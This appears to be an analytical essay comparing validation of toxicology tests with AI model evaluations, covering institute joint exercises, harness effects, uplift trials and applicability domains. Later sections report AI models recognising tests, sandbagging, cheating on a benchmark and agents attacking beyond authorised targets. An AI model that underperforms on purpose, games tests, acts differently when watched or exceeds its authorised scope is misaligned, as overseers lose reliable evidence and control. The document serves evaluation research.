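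A long dispute about hormone-disrupting chemicals suggests what can happen without a ring trial. Some scientists believe that these chemicals have effects at very low doses, and they cite the many studies that report them. Others cite studies that found different effects or none. *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors* calls blinded trials in several laboratories the gold standard, and says that nobody has run one for these effects in 25 years of research. The lack of a trial does not show that the effects are unreal. But hundreds of studies that use different doses, measurements and statistics are much weaker evidence than one trial in which five laboratories follow the same procedure.

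### The AI safety institutes' joint exercises

The nearest thing to a ring trial for AI evaluations comes from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test advanced AI models. It has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members ran three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025:

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
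|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models for leaks and fraud, and two for hacking |
| Tests | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages, and hacking tasks | Leaks and fraud in nine languages, and hacking tasks |
| Who ran the models | US, UK and Singapore, with the US alone on the 14 languages | Singapore, with repeats by Japan and Australia in one language each; UK alone on hacking | Singapore on leaks and fraud, with variations by France and Korea; UK, EU AI Office and Australia on hacking |

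The members' exercises provide some of the first public evidence on whether separate institutes get the same result. The members ran them to learn how to test models together and did not claim to be validating anything.

### November 2024: one model in three institutes

The pilot came closest to the basic design of a ring trial, because three institutes ran the same tests on the same model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first got 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

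The institutes shared their code and transcripts to find out why. They traced the differences to limits on answer length and to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text. A model that solves a problem correctly can still score zero on it if its answer is cut off or the software extracts the wrong number. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the standard deviation of the three scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

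The problem with Singapore's first score is the AI counterpart of the treated culture plates. The training stage of a ring trial is meant to find such problems. But the institutes corrected this one after seeing each other's scores, and people tend to stop looking for errors once the numbers match. In a ring trial, they would have finalized the protocol and then tested new samples without seeing each other's results. The mathematics test was also too easy to check agreement well, because when a model gets nearly everything right, different laboratories' scores have little room to differ.

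On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately used different prompts:

| Institute | Prompting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed instructions, with the model told to reason step by step | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The UK and US scores are more than nine points apart, although both margins of error are less than half a point. Each margin describes only the uncertainty in one institute's result under its own set-up, so a reader couldn't tell from the British figure that an American team could get 82.7 from the same model. If a protocol doesn't specify the prompt, such differences become part of the between-laboratory variance.

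The pilot had no coded samples, since the participants all knew they were testing Llama. An organiser could send institutes unnamed models, including some secretly trained to be better or worse at the task. The models' identities might not stay secret for long, because evaluators can often guess a model from its style or ask it.

The institutes had one advantage over toxicologists, because anyone can download an identical copy of an open model, and the copy does not degrade in transit as a chemical sample can.

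### February 2025: ten languages and many graders

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise with six other members, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The larger part of the exercise tested whether two models handled harmful requests safely in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran the models and used a third model as an automated judge. People at each participating institute then graded the answers in languages they knew.

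Here the institutes mostly graded different material, so the exercise could not measure how well they agreed. Translation also changed some of the samples. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a more neutral word for "copy". Another set of prompts tested respect for copyright, but a request for T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was not a valid test when Canadians graded it, because the poem is out of copyright in Canada.

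Graders disagreed even when the answers were similar. A model gave much the same reply in English and French when asked how someone might disable copyright protection. The English grader thought the reply was too vague to help a criminal, but the French grader disagreed. In Korea, one reviewer changed their mind when grading the same answer again, so that reviewer's grading was not repeatable.

The automated judge had a clearer weakness in that it missed many unacceptable answers. On one set of 400 Japanese answers from the first model, human graders found 81 unacceptable, and the judge missed 40 of them. For the second model, it missed 19 of 30 unacceptable answers. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details.

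Japan's team noted that human graders could see which model had produced an answer and what the automated judge had decided. This may have biased them towards the judge's verdict, so the true disagreement could be larger than reported. Hiding that information would have been an easy form of coding.

Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests, on slightly different computing set-ups. These runs were the part of the exercise most like a ring trial, but the main analysis used a single run per language from Singapore. Singapore had checked consistency beforehand with three English runs and two Japanese ones, and judged them close enough. In a ring trial, the protocol would have included a criterion for how close the runs needed to be.

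The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed on prompts and software at the outset, and the Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time compared with the pilot. But only the UK ran the hacking tests, using Mistral Large, so they don't show whether other institutes would get the same result with the same set-up.

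### July 2025: a shared starting point

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports some improvements in grading. Singapore kept the automated verdicts separate so they would not influence human graders, and Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's grades for the English tasks. Two automated judges still disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

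In the hacking part, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia started from common settings and gave each model ten attempts at every task. Repeatability was modest. Of the 79 Intercode tasks, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so with 39. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

The institutes concentrated on what happened when each of them changed different settings, such as the tools available or the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They could also have used the common settings to measure the variance between institutes, but did not. Their statistical model included terms for the settings, the AI models and the tasks, but none for the institute. If one institute had a faulty set-up, they could have mistaken the fault for the effect of a setting.

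Faults of this kind did occur. One task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, neither model succeeded. In one transcript, the agent failed to download a file that the evaluators could open in a web browser, so the virtual machine was probably to blame. Like the plastic dishes, a virtual machine can spoil a test for reasons unrelated to what is being tested. Running a known solution through every task beforehand would serve as a positive control.

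The institutes also divided the analysis among themselves instead of giving it to an independent statistician. The detailed analysis found that Model E did worse at higher temperatures while Model F was largely unaffected, but the summary of key findings reverses the two models. In the leaks and fraud part, the Canadian team gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1% and the French team gives 60%, possibly because they treated ungradable tasks differently. An outside statistician working from the raw data would probably have caught both discrepancies.

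The network has since worked on common guidance. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss best practices for automated evaluations, according to the US standards agency NIST (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (2026) links to a best practice document from the network. Common guidance could make the institutes' methods more alike, but they would still need to run the same evaluation separately to find out how much their results differ.

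## Whether the test predicts the harm

Five institutes could run the same evaluation, get the same score, and all be wrong about what the model can do outside the test. A ring trial of a toxicity test cannot rule out that kind of error either.

To show that a test is relevant, its developers need evidence that connects the result to the harm. They can explain the biology that leads from what the test measures to the effect on a person. They can also run the test on reference chemicals and count how often the result is correct, which requires already knowing the correct result for each chemical.

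### Relevance by mechanism

Toxicologists understand skin allergy fairly well. An allergy-causing chemical first binds to proteins in the skin. Skin cells react, immune cells called dendritic cells become active, and white blood cells then multiply in nearby lymph nodes. Toxicologists call this kind of sequence an adverse outcome pathway, and the OECD published one for skin allergy in 2013. *Reduced specificity for the local lymph node assay for lipophilic chemicals* (Natsch, Kleinstreuer and Asturiol, 2023) lists a Test Guideline for each of the four steps. The test for the first step needs no cells, because it measures whether the chemical reacts with short pieces of protein.

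With this kind of evidence, a developer can argue for a test without comparing its results with those from animals. In *A framework for establishing scientific confidence in new approach methodologies*, van der Zalm, Barroso and colleagues (2022) want regulators to give human biology more weight when they judge non-animal tests. The group includes scientists from PETA's science consortium, the OECD, and American and European agencies. Their example is the rabbit eye test, which the OECD adopted in 1981 without formal validation. A later review compared rabbit and human eyes and concluded that the rabbit test is not a valid standard for judging new tests.

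A mechanism can show that a test measures a real step towards the harm, but not how often chemicals that trigger that step go on to cause the harm. A chemical might bind strongly to proteins in a test tube but never get through a person's skin. The developer also has to choose a cut-off, which is hard without chemicals whose effects are known. In practice, as van der Zalm and colleagues acknowledge, regulators have relied heavily on how well a new test matches existing results, which usually come from animals.

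### How often animal tests agree with themselves

In the rabbit eye test, a technician puts a chemical in a rabbit's eye and scores the damage over up to 21 days. Companies have filed thousands of these studies under EU chemical law, often several for the same substance. Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Draize Eye Irritation Testing and its Prediction*, used the filings to find out how often a repeat test gave the same result. Their analysis covered 491 substances, and Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies*, list the figures for all four categories:

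| Result of one test | Chance that another test gives the same result |
|---|---|
| Serious eye damage | 73% |
| Irritation | 33% |
| Mild irritation | 16% |
| No irritation | 94% |

If one test of a substance found serious damage, there was a 10% chance that another would find no irritation. After either of the middle results, the most likely outcome of another test was no irritation. Of the 86 substances for which at least one test found mild irritation, 77 also had a test that found none.

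About three-quarters of the substances in the wider data set were non-irritants, so the 94% is less impressive than it looks. The figures also combine differences between rabbits with differences between laboratories, and the software that read the filings could classify only 491 of the 1,279 substances with repeat studies. *Retrospective analysis of the Draize test for serious eye damage/eye irritation* isolated the variation within the test by resampling old results. About 12% of the chemicals classed as irritants could have come out as unclassified, and at least 11% of those classed as causing serious damage could have come out as irritants. The test is therefore more consistent at the extremes of the scale than in the middle. When two other analyses merged the middle categories, repeat tests agreed 71% and 88% of the time.

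The main animal test for skin allergy is the local lymph node assay, which ICCVAM's panel reviewed in 1998. A technician puts the chemical on the ears of mice and measures whether cells in the nearby lymph nodes multiply at least three times as much as in untreated mice. *Analysis of Publically Available Skin Sensitization Data from REACH Registrations 2008–2014* reports that when scientists retested 22 of the chemicals used as standards for the test, they got the same result only 77% of the time.

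Karmaus and colleagues report similar figures for other tests. Repeats of a rodent test for oestrogen-like effects agreed 74% of the time (118 chemicals), and repeats of a rodent test for effects on male hormones agreed 72% of the time (25 chemicals). For cancer, one analysis found that rats and mice gave the same answer for 74% of chemicals, and another found only 36%. *Predicting toxicity of chemicals*, which promotes software as an alternative to animals, puts the chance that a repeat study confirms a toxic finding at 69% on average, based on 350 to 700 chemicals per hazard.

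Some of this variation comes from poor studies. OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) reports that classifications from the mouse test are highly reproducible once experts have removed studies that fail quality criteria. Most exceptions were chemicals close to a cut-off. But few chemicals had several results to compare, and the OECD calls the conclusion preliminary. Karmaus and colleagues also warn against treating variability as proof that a test is invalid, because both animals and people vary.

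### The ceiling on apparent accuracy

If the reference test makes mistakes, a new test will look worse than it is. Suppose an animal test gives a yes-or-no answer and is right with probability p. Suppose also that it is equally likely to be wrong about harmful and harmless chemicals, and that its errors in one run are independent of its errors in the next. Two runs agree when both are right or both are wrong:

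Agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two runs agree 80% of the time, then:

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.8 − 1)) ÷ 2 = 0.887

Each run is therefore right about 89% of the time. A perfect new test would match a single run of the animal test only when that run was right, so it would appear about 89% accurate. In a validation study of 100 chemicals, it would appear to make about 11 mistakes, all of which would actually be errors in the animal test. If two runs of the animal test agreed only 70% of the time, a perfect new test would appear about 82% accurate.

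van der Zalm and colleagues say that nobody should expect a new test to predict the animal test better than the animal test predicts itself. Under the assumptions above, that limit is slightly too low. A new test that was exactly as good as the animal test, with independent errors, would match it 80% of the time, and a better one would score between 80% and 89%. A score of 85% would mean that the new test was right about 95% of the time. A regulator who demanded 90% agreement would reject even a perfect test.

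Repeating the reference test helps if the errors are independent. With three runs per chemical and a majority vote, the reference would be right about 96% of the time. That would take three times as many animals, and it would not correct an error that recurs in every run.

### When the reference makes the same mistake every time

Mice seem to make such an error with oily chemicals. Natsch and colleagues compared the mouse test for skin allergy with two overlapping sets of human data:

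| Human data | Chemicals that cause allergy in people: mouse test correct | Chemicals that do not: mouse test correct |
|---|---|---|
| OECD's strictly selected patch tests (56 chemicals) | 44 of 47 | 2 of 9 |
| Larger set that includes expert judgement (96 chemicals) | 67 of 68 | 11 of 28 |

The mouse test rarely missed a chemical that causes allergies, but it often gave false alarms. Many of these were for chemicals that dissolve more than about 3,000 times as readily in an oily solvent as in water. In the smaller set, the mouse test was positive for 11 such chemicals, of which only six cause allergies in people. A new test that matched the human results perfectly would be negative for the other five. If validators treated the mouse results as correct, they would count those five as misses and calculate the new test's sensitivity for these chemicals as 55%.

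An OECD rule may rest partly on this kind of error. The guideline for the h-CLAT cell test says that users should not consider negative results for oily chemicals, because the test had missed many that were positive in mice. Denmark suggested that oily chemicals hardly reach the cells because they dissolve poorly in the watery liquid around them. But 10 of the 12 oily chemicals that the test had "missed" damaged the cells, so those 10 must have reached the cells. Natsch and colleagues suspect that oily chemicals irritate the mice's skin, and that the irritation makes lymph node cells multiply without any allergy. Nobody has proved this in the mouse test itself. Natsch works for Givaudan, a fragrance company with an interest in the answer, although the co-authors work for NICEATM and the EU's Joint Research Centre.

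Validators could have spotted the problem earlier if they had chosen more oily reference chemicals known to be negative in guinea pigs. The chemicals ICCVAM used to assess the mouse test included 63 oily ones, but only four of those were known to be negative in guinea pigs. The mouse test was positive for two of the four, but the sample was too small to raise concern. Even the official list of harmless reference chemicals now looks less reliable. When OECD experts reviewed the evidence on five of them, they found only one clearly negative in mice and rated another, salicylic acid, as positive.

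### Human data

Human results are the obvious remedy, since the tests are meant to protect people. For skin allergy, laboratories have tested many chemicals by putting patches on volunteers. OECD experts compiled 2,277 such results from more than 1,700 publications going back to the late 1950s. About 73% of the usable results did not show clearly whether the chemical causes allergies, mainly because most studies had used a single dose. A reaction at a very high dose, or no reaction at a very low one, is not enough to classify a chemical. The experts could classify 66 chemicals, of which only 11 were harmless.

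Those 66 were still worth the effort. A defined approach combines several sources of information, such as cell tests and computer models, by a fixed rule. Van der Zalm and colleagues report an earlier comparison with human data in which several defined approaches were right 76% to 85% of the time about whether a chemical causes allergies, while the mouse test was right 74% of the time. If the comparison had used mouse results as the right answers, no method could have scored higher than the mouse test.

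For most other effects, good human data are scarce, and experts often disagree about which reference to use instead. The National Academies' *Using 21st Century Science to Improve Risk-Related Evaluations* (2017), a report by scientific advisers to the US government, suggests holding workshops to agree on reference standards and shared lists of chemicals. It also describes ways to build a reference by combining the results of several imperfect tests, which works best when the tests make different mistakes.

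### A trial with novices in a laboratory

An AI evaluation needs reference data too. If an evaluator claims that high scores on biology questions mean a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, they have to compare those scores with something closer to the harm. One option is a human uplift trial, which measures how much better people perform a task with a model than without one.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which would normally block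 dangerous requests, were off.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were told the goal of each task but had no protocol and had to work out which materials to use. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from. The main outcome, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus with a fluorescent marker.

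Only nine people succeeded, four of the 77 with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models having cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

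Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. An analysis that the team designed afterwards pooled all five tasks and estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

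The leading models were already outperforming experts on written biology tests. The trial is good evidence that those scores did not mean a novice with a chatbot could easily do the work of a trained virologist, at least for the models and users in the trial.

The trial cannot calibrate the scores themselves, though. To do that, researchers would need to test models with low, medium and high scores and see whether people got more help from the higher-scoring ones. Participants could switch freely between models, so the result is a single estimate for access to all of them. Using it to calibrate the scores would be a bit like trying to validate a cell test by giving volunteers one mixture of chemicals.

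The trial was not a worst case either. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture to a model. Hong and colleagues also note that newer tools designed for biology have appeared since. But participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the tasks were easier than a real project would be.

### Incidents, experts and trained models

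Records of real incidents are more direct evidence of the harm than any trial. If criminals used a model to break into a hospital's network, evaluators could check how the model had scored on their practice networks. A low score would be clear evidence that the test had failed to predict the harm.

Incident records mostly supply positive cases. A model with no known incidents might be harmless, its safeguards might be working, or people might be misusing it without being caught. Toxicologists have a similar difficulty with records of how people have used a chemical. The OECD's experts excluded such records from their human reference data, which had nine harmless chemicals. Natsch and colleagues used a larger set that included these records and had 28 harmless chemicals, but it had less documentation of where each judgement came from. An AI evaluator who required firm proof before counting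 a model as harmless might have no negative cases.

Expert judgement could fill some gaps, but it seems more dependable when experts summarise existing evidence about a case than when they guess what a new experiment will show. On the 55 chemicals in both human data sets, the expert classifications matched the stricter ones for 53. This is encouraging, although the two sets drew partly on the same patch tests. The experts and experienced forecasters who tried to predict the laboratory trial did much worse. They expected 12% of people to succeed without models and 27% with them, which overestimated both success rates and the benefit of having a model. The researchers had also expected growing cells to be hard for novices, but more than half of those without models managed it.

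Evaluators could also create their own reference cases. They might train one copy of a model to plant security flaws in the code it writes, leave another unchanged, and check whether a test distinguishes them. The trained models would serve as the reference chemicals.

The main worry is that a property deliberately trained into a model may be cruder than one that develops by accident. A test could catch every model that plants flaws obviously and miss one that plants them rarely and carefully. ECVAM's committee avoided a similar problem when it limited the number of extreme acids and alkalis on its list. Evaluators would also have to confirm, without using the test they were validating, that the training had worked.

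### How many cases are enough

Suppose evaluators train 20 models to have a dangerous property, and a test detects all 20. It would be tempting to conclude that the test never misses. But if its true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all 20 is (1 − m)²⁰. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 14%. At that rate, the test would miss about seven of the next 50 dangerous models. To bring the upper bound below 5%, evaluators would need no misses across 59 dangerous models.

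Even this assumes the cases are independent. Twenty models trained from the same original may share whatever makes them easy to detect, just as nine runs on one chemical are little evidence about the next chemical. Small samples are a problem in toxicology too. The mouse test correctly classified two of the nine harmless chemicals in the stricter human data, so the 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from 2% to 60%.

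### Whether AI evaluations measure what they claim to

Critics of AI evaluation usually describe the problem as one of construct validity, an idea from psychology. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) argues that tests of AI agents are much less valid than the people who use them assume, because errors enter at three stages and compound. The tasks may not represent the ability in question, the software that imitates a human user may not behave like one, and the grading may be unreliable. If the three stages preserved 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, only 42% would remain.

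An audit that Caban cites found flawed tasks in seven of ten agent benchmarks. The flawed tasks included a set of airline booking tasks, 38% of which an agent passed by doing nothing. In another experiment, changing the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. A third analysis sorted almost 195,000 benchmark questions by the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act and found none about self-replication or evading human oversight.

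Other parts of the argument are weaker. Caban's survey does not show how often papers omit a chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. Of its 55 papers, 26 reported none, but Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular failures. A missing statistic also does not prove that the grading was bad. The multiplication is, as Caban says, a rule of thumb. The grading stage could not be measured for any of the paper's five benchmark set-ups, so nobody can calculate how much validity those tests have left.

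The usual reply is that flawed tests can still show the direction of a difference, and Caban agrees that they are not worthless. If an agent can pass 38% of the tasks by doing nothing, a score of 40% means very little, but a model that scores 70% has probably done something that a model scoring 45% could not. Flaws that affect every model equally change the scores more than the ranking. The laboratory trial fits this reply fairly well. The biology tests suggested that models could help, and people who had access to the models did get somewhat further, but the tests were a poor guide to how much further.

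The direction of a difference in scores is less dependable when a flaw affects some models more than others. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's rank against other models depends on how METR counts its cheating. Many safety decisions also require knowing the level, not just the direction. A rising score can justify more tests, but it does not show whether a model is safe to release.

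## Which chemicals, or which AI models, a validated test covers

A test's accuracy figures describe how well it did on the samples in its validation study. People who then use it on new samples assume it works about as well on those. Toxicologists limit this assumption to the test's applicability domain, the range of substances and effects for which studies have shown that the test works.

### Where a test stops working

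The direct peptide reactivity assay (DPRA), a cell-free skin allergy test with well-documented limits, checks whether a chemical binds to proteins. OECD's *Test Guideline No. 442C* (2023) describes the method. A technician mixes the chemical with two short synthetic pieces of protein (peptides) and leaves the mixtures in the dark for about 24 hours. A machine then measures how much of each peptide is left, and the result is positive if the average loss across the two exceeds 6.38%. Judged against the mouse test, the DPRA correctly classified 88 of 109 chemicals that cause allergies and 37 of 48 that do not.

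Some kinds of chemical defeat the method, for reasons that chemists understand:

| Kind of chemical | What goes wrong | What a result is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Metal compounds | They react with proteins in a different way | The test does not apply |
| Chemicals that cause allergies only after the body's enzymes convert them | The test contains no enzymes | A negative may be wrong |
| Chemicals that dissolve poorly | Less of the chemical reaches the peptides | A positive counts, but a negative settles nothing |
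| Chemicals that make the peptides join to each other | Peptide disappears without binding to the chemical | A positive may be wrong |

A test can therefore give reliable positive results for a chemical but unreliable negative ones. Suppose a solvent dissolves poorly and 10% of the peptide disappears. The result is positive even though much of the solvent never reached the peptide, so a regulator can rely on it. If only 3% disappears, the result is negative, but the loss might have exceeded the cut-off had more of the solvent dissolved.

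The evidence can also be stronger in some parts of a domain than in others. For its defined approaches to skin allergy, OECD sorted 168 reference chemicals by how they are likely to bond with proteins. Twenty-nine matched a reaction called Michael addition and 28 matched another common type, but only one matched nucleophilic addition. A company with a new chemical of that last type therefore has only one precedent to compare it with.

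Sometimes the limit itself is based on little evidence. The disputed rule against using negative h-CLAT results for oily chemicals came from an analysis of 31 such chemicals, only four of which were negative in the mouse test.

Toxicologists can deal with these gaps by combining tests or by declining to give an answer. OECD's *Guideline No. 497* presents defined approaches, which combine tests, as a way to overcome some limits of single methods. One defined approach follows the majority of three tests but disregards results close to a cut-off, which can leave up to 17% of chemicals "inconclusive", according to OECD.

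The test is usually presumed to work for chemicals without a known problem. An older edition of OECD's *TG442B*, which covers a variant of the mouse test, listed certain metals, some detergent-like irritants and poorly soluble substances as possible exceptions. It treated the test as applicable to all other substances unless their properties gave reason for doubt.

### Why a result for a new chemical can be trusted

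Suppose a company runs the DPRA on a new solvent and gets a negative result. Nobody yet knows whether the solvent causes allergies. The company's case for trusting the result has four premises:

1. The solvent resembles the reference chemicals in the ways that affect the test.
2. The solvent does not change between the test and its use.
3. The solvent does not respond to being tested.
4. Knowing the protocol does not alter the result.

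If these premises hold, the solvent is like another draw from the population the reference chemicals came from, and the test's chance of being right about it should roughly match its accuracy on those chemicals. The DPRA was right about 125 of 157 chemicals (80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 73% to 85%). Without the premises, the 80% describes only those 157 chemicals.

Toxicologists check resemblance when they define the domain, and they also check stability. The OECD wants laboratories in a validation study to use the same batch of each chemical where possible, and wants the chemicals to stay stable in storage for at least as long as the study lasts. A few chemicals cause allergies only after reacting outside the body, such as with air, though the DPRA detects most of these. Chemicals that cause allergies only after enzymes act on them are a bigger problem, but the guideline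 lists them as a limitation, so regulators know to look for other evidence.

The last two premises need no checking for the solvent itself, because a solvent cannot detect that it is being tested or read a Test Guideline. Validation studies use coded samples because the technicians can do both. A manufacturer could exploit a known blind spot in the test by choosing a chemical that only enzymes activate, but studying the protocol would not let it change how a given chemical reacts.

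### New models and old reference cases

Chemists can compare a new solvent with an old one by its structure, how readily it dissolves in oil, and the reactions it undergoes, and they know why each of these matters to the test. Evaluators can list a new model's developer, size and training methods, but they have no established way to tell from these whether a particular test will still measure what it used to.

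A test can give different results for two models and still be working. OpenAI built an evaluation after an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it is authorised to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. If the test is accurate for both models, the difference is a real improvement, just as the DPRA can correctly give different results for two solvents. But because the results differ so much, nobody should use Sol's result as evidence about Astra.

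It is harder to tell whether the test's accuracy carries over to a new model. METR's time-horizon test had problems with Sol because Sol cheated so often. Yet Sol had the same kind of input and output as its predecessors, so the test would have seemed to cover it until someone read the transcripts.

New models also tend to fall outside the range of older ones. The OECD wants reference data for a replacement test to cover strong, moderate, weak and negative responses. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games run by the ARC Prize Foundation, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up. Evaluators who had validated a test on models like GPT-5.5 and Sol would have had no reference case close to Astra. The most capable models are usually the ones regulators most want to test.

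For these reasons, the toxicologists' presumption that a test works unless someone has found a problem seems too generous for AI. The presumption is reasonable for solvents because peptide tests fail for few reasons, most of them known, but AI evaluators are still discovering new ways for their tests to fail.

### The harness is part of what is tested

An AI model's behaviour can change a great deal while its weights, the numbers that define it, stay the same. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) counts the prompt format, the inference settings and the environment in which a model runs as part of what an evaluation measures. Even a mismatch in the special marker a model expects at the start of its input can shift a score substantially.

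ARC-AGI-3 provides an unusually clear example. A model has to work out the rules and goal of each game without instructions, and the score compares the number of moves it needs with the number people need. In September 2026 the foundation published results for Astra with two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for each level of reasoning effort:

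| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, so it is fairer to compare the harnesses within each row, where effort is the same. Their scores differ by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 at low effort. More effort mostly raises the score with the Standard harness but hardly changes it with the Provider Adapter. An evaluator therefore could not convert a score from one harness to the other by adding a fixed amount.

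OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in harnesses that raise its models' scores, but the foundation's own results for Astra suggest that the effect is real.

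People can easily overlook the harness when they compare models. TNW, a technology news site, points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that news outlets widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. TNW admits that it made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

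A laboratory running the DPRA can measure the peptides with a different set-up, but the OECD wants it to show that the new set-up is equivalent, for example by testing ten listed chemicals. Evaluators could similarly check a new harness by running it on models with known scores. The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses would clearly fail such a check.

But users also run the model through a harness, so it is more than laboratory equipment. It is a bit like the other ingredients in a pesticide, which can affect how much of the active ingredient gets through the skin, so results from testing the active ingredient alone may not apply to the product. A developer could test a model with a simple harness and sell it with a better one, or a customer could build a better one later. In either case, the system would have changed between test and use, even if the weights stayed the same.

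A model's score also depends on how much computing it can use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI says evaluators should report such a score as a lower bound.

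A weak harness is like a solvent that does not dissolve the test chemical. It can hide a model's ability, but it is less likely to make the model appear to have an ability it lacks. If a model breaks into a practice network with a poor harness and a small budget, evaluators have good evidence that it can do so, but they learn much less if it fails. A faulty harness might still produce a false success by letting the model find the hidden file without breaking in, just as peptides can disappear in the DPRA without binding to the chemical.

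The best harness for a test depends on the test's purpose. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness as a way to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and uses the Provider Adapter to test what a model can do with its developer's own tools. A regulator who wants to know how much damage a model could help someone do would need a harness closer to the Provider Adapter, or a better one.

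### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a chemical, an AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested. If it then behaves differently, the result describes only its behavior during tests. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills (evaluators call this sandbagging) or behave unusually well on a test of conduct.

OpenAI reports that Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Apollo gave the model reasons to believe that high scores might lead people to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly almost every time, so its answers gave little sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Apollo found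 no such signs in the comparison samples.

There is good evidence that the model often suspected a test, but not that this changed its answers. The true share may be higher than 52%, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The result also comes from one model in one kind of test, as summarised by the model's developer.

Even so, recognition on this scale makes good behaviour harder to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability b when it does not recognise a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a share r of the tests, evaluators will see:

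Observed rate of misconduct = (1 − r) × b

With b = 10% and r = 52%, evaluators would see misconduct in 4.8% of runs, less than half the true rate. With r = 95%, they would see it in 0.5% of runs and would have a 37% chance of seeing none in a test of 200 runs. They could try to correct for this by counting only the runs in which the model showed no suspicion, but those might be the runs with the least temptation to misbehave, and the correction depends on the written reasoning being complete.

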